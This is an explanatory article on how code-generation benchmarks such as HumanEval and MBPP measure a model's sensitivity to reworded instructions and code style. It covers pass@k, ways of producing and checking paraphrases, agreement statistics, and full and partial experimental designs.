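# Testing code-generating language models with reworded instructions and varied code styles

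## What changes when the same coding task is asked in different words?

A code benchmark is a set of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. Each problem has a description of what the program should do and a set of tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. An evaluator gives the model the description and counts the problem as solved if the model's program passes every test. Most benchmarks contain only one description per problem, but people could ask for the same program in many other ways, and a model that succeeds with one description may fail with another. Some researchers therefore write several descriptions of each problem, vary the style of the code that goes with them, and measure how much the score changes.

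### From description to score

Two benchmarks from 2021 set the pattern for later ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems written by hand because the public code used to train the paper's models already contained solutions to many existing problems. Each prompt is the beginning of a function, with its name and inputs (the signature) and a docstring, which is a comment explaining what the function should do, often with an example or two. One easy problem, `incr_list`, has the docstring "Return list with elements incremented by 1." The model writes the rest of the function, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check whether it works.

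MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, came from Google a month later. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write 974 problems, most of them one sentence long, with three tests each. The prompt uses the same wording around every problem. It tells the model that it is an expert Python programmer, states the problem, and lists the tests that the code should pass.

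Both teams scored functional correctness, meaning whether the generated code passes the task's tests. An older method compares the generated text with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that this works badly, since wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. Tests are also better for studying style, because a program can pass even if it uses different names, a different layout and a different kind of loop from the reference.

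A program can pass a problem's tests and still be wrong. One MBPP problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. None of its three tests uses a string with more than two occurrences, so every program that the best model wrote passed by deleting all of them. After writing harder tests for 50 problems, Austin and colleagues estimated that about 12% of their apparent solutions would fail such tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, and the share of problems that models solved at the first attempt fell by up to 19.3%. In *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), Wang, Jiang and colleagues hand-checked 1,557 distinct programs that had passed their tests on another benchmark and rejected 286 as incorrect.

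A model's output is also partly random, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one run and a broken one on the next. Evaluators deal with this by generating many programs per task and reporting pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all tests. Suppose the model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick k programs out of the n, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those picks contain nothing but failures. So for one task

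$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

If three of ten programs pass, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3 for k = 1, which is the pass rate, and 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, for k = 5. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives about 0.83. It treats the five programs as draws with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice, and its estimates are too low on average. Chen and colleagues used n = 200. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

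The choice of k in pass@k affects whether a test can detect the effect of rewording. If a rewording lowers a model's chance of success on each try from 0.3 to 0.15, pass@1 halves, but pass@100 stays almost exactly 1.

HumanEval and MBPP are now mainly of historical interest as measures of coding skill. Current models exceed 90% pass@1 on both, according to *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026). In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) describes even the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as legacy benchmarks that provide a link to earlier work. Kadam names Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE as the coding benchmarks that developers most often report at the leading model launches of 2026. Both test coding agents, which are language models that read files, run tools and edit code over many steps, on longer tasks. Much of the research on rewording still uses HumanEval and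 MBPP, and their problems are small enough to see exactly what a rewording has changed.

### Task, prompt and template

*TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a task from a prompt. A task is the program behaviour to be produced, however anyone describes it, such as computing the n-th Fibonacci number. A prompt is the full text that a model receives for one task. There are indefinitely many prompts for the Fibonacci task. Some define the sequence, some give examples, and some do neither.

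Many prompts are made from templates. *State of What Art?*, by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, defines an instruction template as a string with placeholders where the evaluator inserts each specific case. The text that wraps each MBPP problem is one example. Another is "Finish the following code generation task:" followed by an empty slot, which an evaluator can use for every problem in HumanEval.

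Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation* that the wording can be changed either in the template that all tasks share or in each task's description. Replacing "Finish" with "Complete" in the template changes all 164 HumanEval prompts at once and leaves every specification as it was. One person can check that change in a few seconds. Rewording the descriptions takes 164 separate rewrites, any of which might lose or add a detail that a test depends on.

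A strict paraphrase keeps both the meaning and the information of the original, but rewording a prompt can remove information. Tambon and colleagues produced 18 prompts per task, some differing only in phrasing and others in how much they disclosed. One task is a function that builds a database query for records within an age range. All five models in the study solved it from the original prompt, which included an example of the finished query. The new prompts left the example out, and the task's estimated difficulty across them was 0.75 on a scale with a maximum of 1. This hardly shows that the models were sensitive to phrasing, because the new prompts no longer showed them the answer's format.

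In a second task from the same study, the wording seems more likely to have caused the failures. The function must check that a list is in ascending order and reject any list with "more than 1 duplicate of the same number". All five models failed. When the prompt instead ruled out lists in which a number "appears more than twice", they wrote more correct programs, and the task's estimated difficulty across all the prompts was only 0.17. The two phrases arguably mean the same thing, but the new one is harder to misread.

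An example from MBPP falls somewhere between these cases. Austin and colleagues noticed that some of their MBPP problems were vague or had odd signatures, so they edited a subset by hand. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their largest model solved 63% in the original form and 79% in the edited form. Most of the edits to problem text that they examined added detail, so the gain came largely from better specification. Chance also played a part, since nine of the 38 problems whose results differed between versions had not been edited.

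### Three things called code style

Code style is how code is written, apart from what it does. Wang and colleagues compared programs written by five models with programs written by human developers and sorted the stylistic differences into 24 types under five headings: formatting, naming and comments, the choice of expressions and statements, control flow, and fault tolerance. Fault tolerance doesn't fit this definition neatly, because checking for invalid input changes what a program does. Such a check counts as style only if the task doesn't specify how to handle invalid input.

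Studies that vary "code style" can be varying quite different things, depending on whose code it is.

A HumanEval prompt contains code, which an evaluator can restyle before giving it to the model. *ReCode* (2022) is a set of such changes to HumanEval and MBPP, covering docstrings, function names, syntax and format. *CodeFort* (2024) gives examples such as changing a function name from snake_case to camelCase, renaming a variable, and splitting one line into two. The docstring changes, which include swapping in synonyms, reword the task description, so only the other changes concern code style.

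Some prompts ask for code in a particular style. *RobuNFR* (Lin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added requests for readable code to ordinary benchmark tasks and worded the request ten ways, including "Focus on readability" and "Enhance the readability of the code". A prompt can also show the style by example. In *Show and Tell* (Bohr, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and then extended a small data-checking tool in 160 sessions. The prompts contained either no style guidance, an instruction to write minimal code, two short functions in a minimal style, or both the instruction and the functions. The programs differed clearly in length and documentation, but nearly all of them worked. Bohr concludes that style and correctness are separable, which is fair for this one task and model. However, so few programs failed that the experiment could hardly have detected a wording that made correct code less likely.

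*The style of the surrounding repository.* A coding agent usually works inside a repository, the full set of files in a software project, and most of the code it reads was written by other people. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrite that code without changing the issue description that sets the agent's task. They rename local variables, swap the branches of a conditional, or insert code that never runs. The rewritten project should return the same values, raise the same errors and have the same outside effects as the original. The same tests judge the agent's repair, so a lasting change in its success rate must come from how the code is written.

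A model that is weak in one of these respects may not be weak in the others. For example, it might continue badly named code without trouble but break a program when asked to make it readable. Kadam cautions that a benchmark that states the desired quality in the prompt measures whether the model follows the instruction, not what it would have written without that instruction.

### One task in four variants

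A small invented task shows how wording and code style combine. The function should count the numbers in a list that lie above a limit. The prompt contains one sentence of instruction and the first lines of the function, which the model has to complete. The sentence comes in two wordings:

- "Complete the function so that it returns how many values in the list are greater than the limit."
- "Finish the function below. Its result should be the number of list entries that exceed the limit."

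The opening lines come in two code styles, one with descriptive names and one with terse names and tight spacing:

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    number_found = 0
    for value in values:
```

```python
def count_above(v, m):
    n=0
    for x in v:
```

A variant is one task in one wording and one code style. Pairing each sentence with each opening gives four variants, and the same three tests judge them all:

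```python
assert count_above([3, 8, 5], 4) == 2
assert count_above([4, 4], 4) == 0
assert count_above([], 1) == 0
```

The middle test determines what "above" means. If one of the sentences had asked for values "of at least" the limit, it would have described a different task, and a model that followed it would fail that test. Both styles keep the same function name because the tests call the function by name, but the input names can change because the tests pass values by position.

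Now suppose a model writes ten programs for each variant, with the following (equally invented) numbers of passes:

| Wording | Descriptive names | Terse names |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete the function…" | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| "Finish the function…" | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

### What a single wording leaves open

This model would have a pass@1 of 0.9 on a benchmark that contained only the top left variant, and 0.3 on one that contained only the bottom right variant. The average over all four is 0.65. Each figure is correct for the variants it covers, but someone who sees only the 0.9 cannot tell whether the model is good at counting numbers above a limit or just does well with that wording and those variable names.

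More sampling does not help. Two hundred programs from the top left variant would pin down the success rate for that variant very precisely and give no information about the other three. The formula for pass@k deals with the randomness of the model's output under a given prompt. The choice of prompt lies outside it. (The gap between nine and eight passes, on the other hand, could easily be luck, and telling luck from sensitivity takes some statistics.)

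Giving every model the same wording may not rank them fairly, because models probably don't all react to a wording in the same way. If they did, each score might be too high or too low, but the order would stay the same. On a simple language exercise about words that sound alike, Mizrahi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of four models under one phrasing and the worst under an equivalent one. Pan and colleagues accordingly say that using a single template distorts both the estimate of how good a model is and the order in which models rank.

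An example from Lin and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret an individual failure. HumanEval problem 83 asks how many n-digit numbers start or end with 1. Given the plain task, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a loop over every candidate, which ran out of time. It wrote a fast but wrong formula when told to "Optimize for performance", and a fast, correct one when told to "Keep performance in mind". An evaluator who used only the "Optimize for performance" prompt would have recorded that the model cannot solve the problem. But the example shows only one program per prompt, and another run might have reversed the results.

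Apart from skill, wording and luck, a model may fail because the prompt leaves out something that the tests require. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, with underspecified prompts and overly strict tests among the main causes. A model may also succeed because it saw the benchmark's exact wording in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent model from Baidu, wrote out 96% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, though none of that text was in its input. The model scored 100% on the benchmark, but only 3.66% when it got no credit for the problems it could recite.

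## How are reworded instructions written and checked for equal meaning?

An evaluator can reword a programming task by hand, by rule, or with a language model, or can collect different wordings from people who are trying to get a program written. Each method sometimes produces a wording that describes a different program, so the evaluator also needs a way to find and discard those wordings.

### Rewording by hand and by rule

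Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, compared hand-written and automatic rewordings. They took 892 Java methods from 33 open-source projects and used the first sentence of each method's documentation as the original description. Four of the researchers divided the methods among themselves and rewrote each description while looking at the code. Half of the rewritten descriptions differed from the original in more than 70% of their words.

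The team also ran the original sentences through two automatic paraphrasers. Back-translation turns a sentence into another language, here French, and then back into English. PEGASUS is a neural network trained to paraphrase. Two people judged every result, and a third settled the 12% to 17% of cases where they disagreed. Back-translation left 100 sentences unchanged. Of the 792 it changed, 87% kept their meaning, compared with 75% for PEGASUS. But back-translation also changed far fewer words, so it had fewer chances to alter the meaning.

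GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant in the study, wrote different code for 46% of the hand-written rewordings than for the original descriptions. The number of methods that passed their tests changed little, from 112 with the originals to 122 with the rewordings. One person wrote each rewording, and no one else checked it. If some rewordings changed the meaning, as a quarter of the PEGASUS sentences did, then some of the differences in code were correct responses to a different request.

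Swapping words for synonyms takes even less work. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) takes its replacements from GloVe, an embedding that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. One of the paper's examples is "Write a Java program to replace a specified character with another character". The nearest neighbours of "character" in GloVe include "protagonist", presumably because "character" in ordinary text usually means a person in a story. Replacing the first "character" with "protagonist" and "with" with "while" produces a request to "replace a specified protagonist while another character".

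That rewording is clearly not a paraphrase, but the error is harder to notice when only "another" is changed to "a". The program must now replace a specified character "with a character", which is grammatical but no longer requires the new character to differ from the old one.

Paul and colleagues keep such sentences on purpose, since users also choose wrong words. They measure how much a description can change before the model's program behaves differently from the one it wrote for the original. This is a reasonable measure of tolerance for bad wording but a poor measure of sensitivity to equivalent wordings, because a model that followed the altered sentence exactly would count as failing. The output of other rules, such as rearranging a template's syntax tree, needs the same check.

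### Two hundred wordings from a language model

A short prompt can get a language model to paraphrase whole sentences instead of single words. The prompt in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asks for "different wording and structure" with the same meaning, intent and sentiment as the original question. It also includes a tip on sentence structure to make the paraphrases more diverse.

Mizrahi and colleagues used this approach in what they believed was the first rigorous test of whether results from a single template can be trusted. Their 39 tasks are mostly about language and reasoning. Ten come from LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. The rest come from two subsets of BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, with 15 from BIG-bench Hard and 14 from BIG-bench Lite. The team reworded each task's template but didn't change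 the individual cases.

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases for LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard in three ways. In the simplest, it rephrased the original template. In the second, it described the task and then wrote templates, all in response to a single prompt. In the third, it did this in three separate calls, first describing the task, then writing an instruction using example inputs and outputs, and finally turning the instruction and examples into a template. A member of the team read every result and rejected any that were incoherent or irrelevant to the task.

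| Method | Accepted, LMENTRY | Accepted, BIG-bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the template | 408 of 461 (89%) | 627 of 734 (85%) |
| Describe, then write, in one prompt | 1,234 of 1,286 (96%) | 630 of 775 (81%) |
| Three separate calls | 514 of 652 (79%) | 937 of 1,091 (86%) |

The method with the best record on LMENTRY has the worst on BIG-bench Hard, so there is no obvious winner.

A second annotator checked 15 templates from each of these 25 tasks. The two agreed on 95% of the LMENTRY templates and 92% of those from BIG-bench Hard. These figures sound better than they are, because people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

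$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each annotator accepts 91% of the templates, chance agreement is 0.91² + 0.09², or about 0.84, and an observed agreement of 0.916 gives a kappa of about 0.49. Mizrahi and colleagues report that value for BIG-bench Hard and 0.77 for LMENTRY, so on the harder tasks the annotators agreed only moderately about which paraphrases were bad.

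The paper reports an average of 240 accepted paraphrases per task for LMENTRY and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, but its totals (2,186 accepted templates for 10 tasks and 2,209 for 15) give averages of about 219 and 147. The higher figures match the averages before filtering. By either count, each task had far more wordings than the one to three that came with the benchmarks.

### What the 39 tasks showed

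The main experiment used 16 open models, all small by current standards, with 100 cases per template. Some one-word edits changed scores greatly. Falcon-7B scored 81% when told to write a word that does not "contain" a letter and 19% when the verb was "have". Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 percentage points on average but raised the score of Flan-T5-XL, a larger version of that model, by 46 points, so neither verb is clearer for every model.

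To see whether templates agree on which models are best, Mizrahi and colleagues treated each template as a judge who ranks the models. With m templates and n models, let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that model i receives and $\bar{R}$ the average of these sums. Kendall's W is

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \quad \text{where} \quad S = \sum_{i}(R_i-\bar{R})^2 \quad \text{and} \quad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

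If every template ranks the models in the same order, the sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the orders have nothing in common, the sums are nearly equal and W is close to 0. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. The paper also reports that 15 of these 25 tasks had a pair of templates that put the models in mostly opposite orders. W is the better summary because it draws on all the templates. Two hundred templates make almost 20,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair will disagree partly by chance.

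GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases might have resembled text that some models had seen in training. The team therefore tested the models on 14 BIG-bench Lite tasks, using 7 to 12 wordings per task that other researchers had written by hand after the models were trained. W ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, so rankings could shift here too. Differences between templates were statistically significant on 7 of the 14 tasks, compared with 21 of the 25 tasks with generated paraphrases, though a dozen templates can reveal less than two hundred can.

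When a model is tested with many templates, Mizrahi and colleagues propose using the maximum score for a developer who will pick one template and keep it, and the average for someone who wants to know how robust the model is. A third score combines the two by multiplying the maximum by 1 − (maximum − average). On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B had a maximum of 0.74, level with the best model, but an average of only 0.17, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32.

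A smaller test added four OpenAI models, for a total of 20. One of its most striking results probably reflects a difference in meaning. The template asks which of two words rhymes with a given word, as in: Which word is a rhyme for "cat", "hat" or "dog"? The model text-davinci-002 scored 8% with this punctuation and 85% when a colon replaced the comma after the first word. With the comma, all three words can be read as one list. The colon rules out that reading, so the jump doesn't prove that the model is sensitive to punctuation itself.

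Mizrahi and colleagues also ranked the models with the rejected paraphrases put back in. The order barely changed, except on one task where they suspect an error in the benchmark's scoring script, and they conclude that manual checking is unnecessary. This is convincing for their design, since one bad template among two hundred barely affects an average. The conclusion doesn't carry over to a code benchmark with five rewordings of each description, because a single bad paraphrase then accounts for a fifth of the task's score.

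### Prompts from 80 students

Questions paraphrased by a model may also be easier for models to answer than questions worded by people. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions in several benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, the worst type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 percentage points on average, while the worst type of word-level noise, such as typos, lowered it by 6.5. Models may cope well with paraphrase, but Romanou and colleagues also suggest that the rewriting might standardise the language and so make the questions easier.

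Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *StudentEval*, collected wordings from people instead. They recruited 80 students at three US institutions who had taken only one programming course, in Python. Each student saw a function's name, its inputs and at least three tests, but no written description, so they could not borrow its phrasing. The student described the function in English, and Codex generated the code. The student then saw which tests failed and could try again or move on. This produced 1,749 prompts for 48 problems, with an average of 36 and a minimum of 14 per problem.

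Only 187 of 637 first attempts worked, although the students had seen similar problems in class. Two experienced teachers then read the failing prompts and removed 74 whose writers had apparently not understood the problem, because those failures would not be evidence about wording.

The team had 12 models generate 200 programs for each prompt. Phi-1, a small model trained on textbook-like material, and the largest Code Llama had similar pass@1 scores on HumanEval, at 51% and 53%. On prompts that students had got to work after several attempts, they scored 36% and 65%. Babe and colleagues suggest that textbook training helps more with prompts from experts than with prompts from beginners. However, these student prompts had all worked with Codex, so a model that responds to descriptions much as Codex does has an advantage.

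Some of the students' prompts succeeded by luck. With the smaller models, nearly 10% of the prompts that had worked for a student had a pass@1 below 0.2. In an earlier version of the paper, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) describe a successful prompt about capitalising every other letter of a word. The prompt reads clearly enough, but StarCoderBase generated at least seven functions from it that behave differently from one another.

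The students' prompts differ in the information they contain, so they are not strict paraphrases of one another. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a student whose first prompt described how to add up a grocery bill with sales tax, and failed. The second prompt repeated the first and added that the result should have no more than two decimal places, and it passed.

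To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues replaced technical terms in the students' prompts with others that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer". They made 65 such substitutions and ran the prompts on two Llama models before and after. Most effects were small or absent, and replacing loose terms with standard ones brought no reliable gain. The earlier analysis by Babe and colleagues had found that prompts containing "return" did better, but students who use that word may also write better prompts in other ways. The clearest losses came from replacing "list" with "set", which is a different data type in Python, and "return" with "print", which also has a different meaning in programming.

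### Did the meaning survive?

People can check paraphrases by reading them, but the result depends on what they look for. Annotators in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues looked for coherence and relevance, but a sentence can be coherent and relevant and still describe a slightly different task. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people instead judged whether reworded prompts set the same task. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78, even though the prompts shared few words. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators agreed about changed prepositions and formal style but not about synonyms or a switch between active and passive voice. They mostly disagreed about whether a sentence sounded natural, which doesn't affect what a program should do.

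A second language model can check thousands of paraphrases for little money. *Same Question, Different Answers* has a model judge whether each paraphrase keeps the same meaning "without adding/removing constraints", which is close to what a code benchmark needs. Romanou and colleagues use a more concrete test, requiring that the correct answer stay the same and that no information needed to reach it be lost. Across all their changes, including typos and deleted words, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all crucial information. However, GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and judged them, though people also checked some. A model that misses a distinction when it rewrites a sentence may well miss it again when it compares the two versions.

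The error rate probably also depends on the subject. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged paraphrased reasoning equivalent to the original in 98% of scientific cases, 93% of mathematical ones and 92% of those about logic. Programming tasks are more like the mathematical and logical cases, since every condition matters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that model judges often gave inconsistent verdicts when the judging prompt was reworded. An evaluator could therefore run several judging prompts and reread the paraphrases on which the verdicts differ.

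Similarity scores require even fewer resources. Paul and colleagues distinguish scores that count shared words, scores that count the edits needed to turn one text into the other, distances between embeddings, and models trained to rate similarity. Scores that count words or edits do not distinguish important words from unimportant ones. For example, an invented task might have the description "Return the text with every comma at the end removed" and two candidate paraphrases. Word overlap here is the number of distinct words that two sentences share, divided by the number that appear in either.

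| Wording | Overlap with original | Result for `"red,"` | Result for `"red,,"` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the text with every comma at the end removed. | 1.00 | `"red"` | `"red"` |
| Return the text with the comma at the end removed. | 0.89 | `"red"` | `"red,"` |
| Strip any trailing commas from the string and give back the rest. | 0.05 | `"red"` | `"red"` |

The first candidate changes one word of the original and describes a different program, while the second describes the same program but shares only the word "the" with the original. A filter that kept paraphrases with an overlap above 0.5 would wrongly keep the first and reject the second. Embeddings would give the second a fairer similarity score, but they would very likely also place the first close to the original, because both sentences are about the same thing. If no test includes a string ending in two commas, a program written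 from the faulty paraphrase passes and the change goes unnoticed.

A check for lost information would catch this case. For 33 of the 48 problems in the student data, Lucchetti and colleagues asked experienced teachers to list the facts that a description needs, usually three to six, and to mark which of them each prompt contained. The list for the comma task would have three items: remove commas, remove only those at the end, and remove all of those. The first candidate leaves out the instruction to remove all of them.

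These lists also help predict whether a prompt will work. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every fact on the list, and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Some prompts succeeded despite a missing fact because the function's name implied it, or because the student had written the tests' expected answers into the description. The method needs an expert for every task, which is practical for 33 problems but difficult for thousands.

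A prompt can include every necessary fact and still be ambiguous. One student's complete prompt used "planet" in its ordinary sense, but the function's input was named `planets`, and the model confused the two. Generated programs can help find such ambiguities. Babe and colleagues run all the programs from one prompt on the same inputs and count how many different sets of outputs appear. A paraphrase is worth rereading if its programs behave in several different ways or all make the same mistake, but it should be dropped only if its meaning has changed. Dropping every paraphrase that lowers the score would hide the sensitivity to wording that the test is meant to measure.

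## How are wordings and code styles combined and sampled?

In a crossed design, an evaluator pairs every wording with every code style. This shows how the two factors interact, but the number of programs grows quickly, so many evaluators test only some of the pairs.

### Building the full grid

The evaluator first chooses the wordings. A template wording applies to every task, so its average effect can be measured across a whole benchmark. A paraphrase of a task's description applies only to that task. The third paraphrases of two different descriptions have nothing in common unless the evaluator wrote both to the same recipe, such as "one short sentence" or "formal English". Without a recipe, an evaluator can measure how much scores vary between paraphrases but not which kind does better.

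Each code style must be a rule that works for every task, such as "use one-letter names", and must not change how the code behaves. All variants of a task must use the same tests, so a style can't change anything the tests refer to.

A script then combines each wording with each style, and a combination can have a fault that neither part has alone. In the invented task of counting the numbers above a limit, both wordings mention "the limit". The descriptive style has an input named `limit`, so the meaning is clear. In the terse style, the inputs are named `v` and `m`, and the model has to infer that `m` is the limit. This is easy when the only other input is a list, but might be impossible with four one-letter inputs. The evaluator should therefore read the finished prompts as well as the separate wordings and styles. In this example, the phrase "greater than the second input" would work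 with both styles.

Finally, the model writes several programs for each variant. Some evaluators save money by taking only one program at temperature zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in the output. That program is roughly the model's most likely output, so it may not change even if a rewording cuts the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6.

If a study combines each of 5 wordings with each of 4 styles, and runs every combination 5 times on 100 tasks, each model writes 100 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 10,000 programs. With a single prompt per task, the same number of runs produces only 500. Repeated runs can require thousands of programs even when wordings and styles aren't combined. In *PromptResponse* (2026), GPT-4o answered five versions of each of HumanEval's 164 prompts ten times, producing 8,200 programs.

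### When two changes interact

A full grid can reveal an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In the invented results for the counting task, "Finish the function…" passed one time fewer than "Complete the function…" when the names were descriptive (8 against 9) and three times fewer when they were terse (3 against 6). The interaction is the difference between these effects, −3 − (−1), or −2 passes out of ten. Suppose an evaluator had changed only one thing at a time and never run the last variant. Adding up the separate effects would have predicted 6 + 8 − 9 = 5 passes for it, and the model managed 3. (With ten runs per variant, that gap could be luck.)

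In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions between output format, persona and urgency, which software companies often specify in the same prompt. The output format was free text, or code wrapped in JSON or XML, which are standard ways of labelling data for other software. The persona was absent, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. Urgency had three levels, ranging from none to a story about a production outage that threatened someone's job. The team ran all 27 combinations on the 164 problems of HumanEval+ with five OpenAI models, producing 22,140 programs.

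Eight of the 27 prompts contain a special format, a persona and some urgency together. For each of these, Jadhav and colleagues compare the actual score with the sum of the separate effects:

$$I = Y_{\text{actual}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{persona}} + \Delta_{\text{urgency}})$$

$Y_{\text{base}}$ is the score with none of the three factors, and each Δ is the change from adding one of them alone. They call $I$ the three-way interaction, though it also includes any interaction between just two of the factors. The largest interaction was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency. Adding the separate effects to the base score gives an expected 85.4%, but the model scored 73.2%, so $I$ is −12.2 percentage points. The average $I$ over all eight prompts was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and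 +1.3 for GPT-4.1.

Jadhav and colleagues describe the negative values as degradation. However, in the case with the largest interaction, combining the two additions cancelled their separate gains and did little further harm. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8% on the plain prompt, 79.3% with JSON alone and 82.9% with extreme urgency alone. With both, its score was almost the same as on the plain prompt.

The baseline also deserves some suspicion. Each Δ is a score minus the baseline, so the formula can be rewritten as

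$$I = Y_{\text{actual}} - Y_{\text{format}} - Y_{\text{persona}} - Y_{\text{urgency}} + 2Y_{\text{base}}$$

If the baseline came out three points too low, all eight values of I would be six points too low, so the eight negative values for GPT-4o-mini are not eight independent pieces of evidence. The results for o3-mini, a reasoning model, suggest that something did go wrong with the plain prompt. It scored only 59.8% on that prompt and between 77% and 92% on every other, including those that added only a persona. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to the model's hidden reasoning, but their script may also have failed to extract some of the code from free text.

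The study still shows why combinations need testing, because nobody could have predicted these scores from the separate effects. It also comes closest to testing every combination of prompt features for code. But it contains no paraphrases, since changing the level of any factor changes the instruction's meaning, and wrapping code in JSON doesn't change the code's style.

### Running part of the grid

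Most evaluators can't afford every combination, and there are several ways to choose a subset. For the grid of 100 tasks, 5 wordings and 4 styles, the options compare as follows, with five runs of each variant:

| Plan | Programs per model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 10,000 | Only wordings and styles outside the grid |
| One change at a time | 4,000 | Every interaction between wording and style |
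| A random quarter of the grid | 2,500 | Interactions within a single task, and others where coverage happens to be thin |
| A balanced quarter of the grid | 2,500 | Interactions within a single task |
| The five most different variants of each task | 2,500 | Small edits with large effects, and most interactions |

Changing one thing at a time means trying all five wordings in one style and all four styles in one wording. That takes eight variants per task, because one variant belongs to both sets. This plan is the easiest to explain, but it uses more variants than the quarter grids and can't detect interactions between wording and style.

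Sampling a random quarter of the grid would give each task five variants on average, but about two of the 100 tasks would get one variant or none, and about four would get nine or more. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reject plain random sampling because of this unevenness. They instead repeatedly pick one of the templates with the fewest evaluations so far and pair it with one of the least-used questions it has not yet been paired with. This spreads the evaluations roughly evenly across templates and across questions.

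A similar idea can combine wordings and styles. The evaluator numbers the wordings from 1 to 5 and puts the tasks in random order. The first task gets wording 1 in style 1, wording 2 in style 2 and so on, returning to style 1 for wording 5. The second task starts from style 2, the third from style 3, and the pattern repeats after four tasks. Each task appears in all five wordings, and each pairing of a wording with a style occurs in 25 tasks, so the evaluator can still estimate whether a wording does worse in terse code on average. If a task fails only when wording 2 is paired with the terse style, the plan has a three in four chance of missing that failure.

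Using each wording and each style equally often is not enough to separate their effects. Suppose an evaluator ran only two variants of the counting task: "Complete…" with descriptive names and "Finish…" with terse names. Each wording and each style would appear once. The scores would be 9 and 3, but the evaluator could not tell whether the wording, the style or the pairing caused the difference.

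Statisticians have worked on partial designs for decades, and *TCARD* (2026) applies nearly balanced ones to prompt engineering. When there are many factors, an expert can also decide in advance which interactions matter. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024) describes a case where there could be 200,000 or more possible combinations. The expert lists the factors whose values should be tested together, and an algorithm builds a much smaller plan that does so. For example, the expert might want to test types of prompt together with generation settings, but fix whether the model sees the code's documentation. The tests then can't reveal interactions with the fixed factor, so the plan's usefulness depends on how well the expert guessed which interactions cause problems.

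Diversity-based sampling chooses wordings by how much their texts differ. One simple method keeps the original prompt, then repeatedly adds the candidate that differs most from everything chosen so far. This avoids testing several near-copies of the same sentence. But the size of a difference in wording doesn't reliably predict its effect on the score. In the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, the templates with "excludes" and "lacks" gave very different results, and a diverse sample would probably omit one of them because their wording is so similar. Diversity-based sampling also favours unusual wordings, so the average score is a poor estimate of performance on the wordings people normally use.

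### Filling the gaps with a model

Maia Polo and colleagues go further and predict the results they don't collect. Their method, PromptEval, gives each template i a quality θ and each question j a difficulty β, and assumes that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

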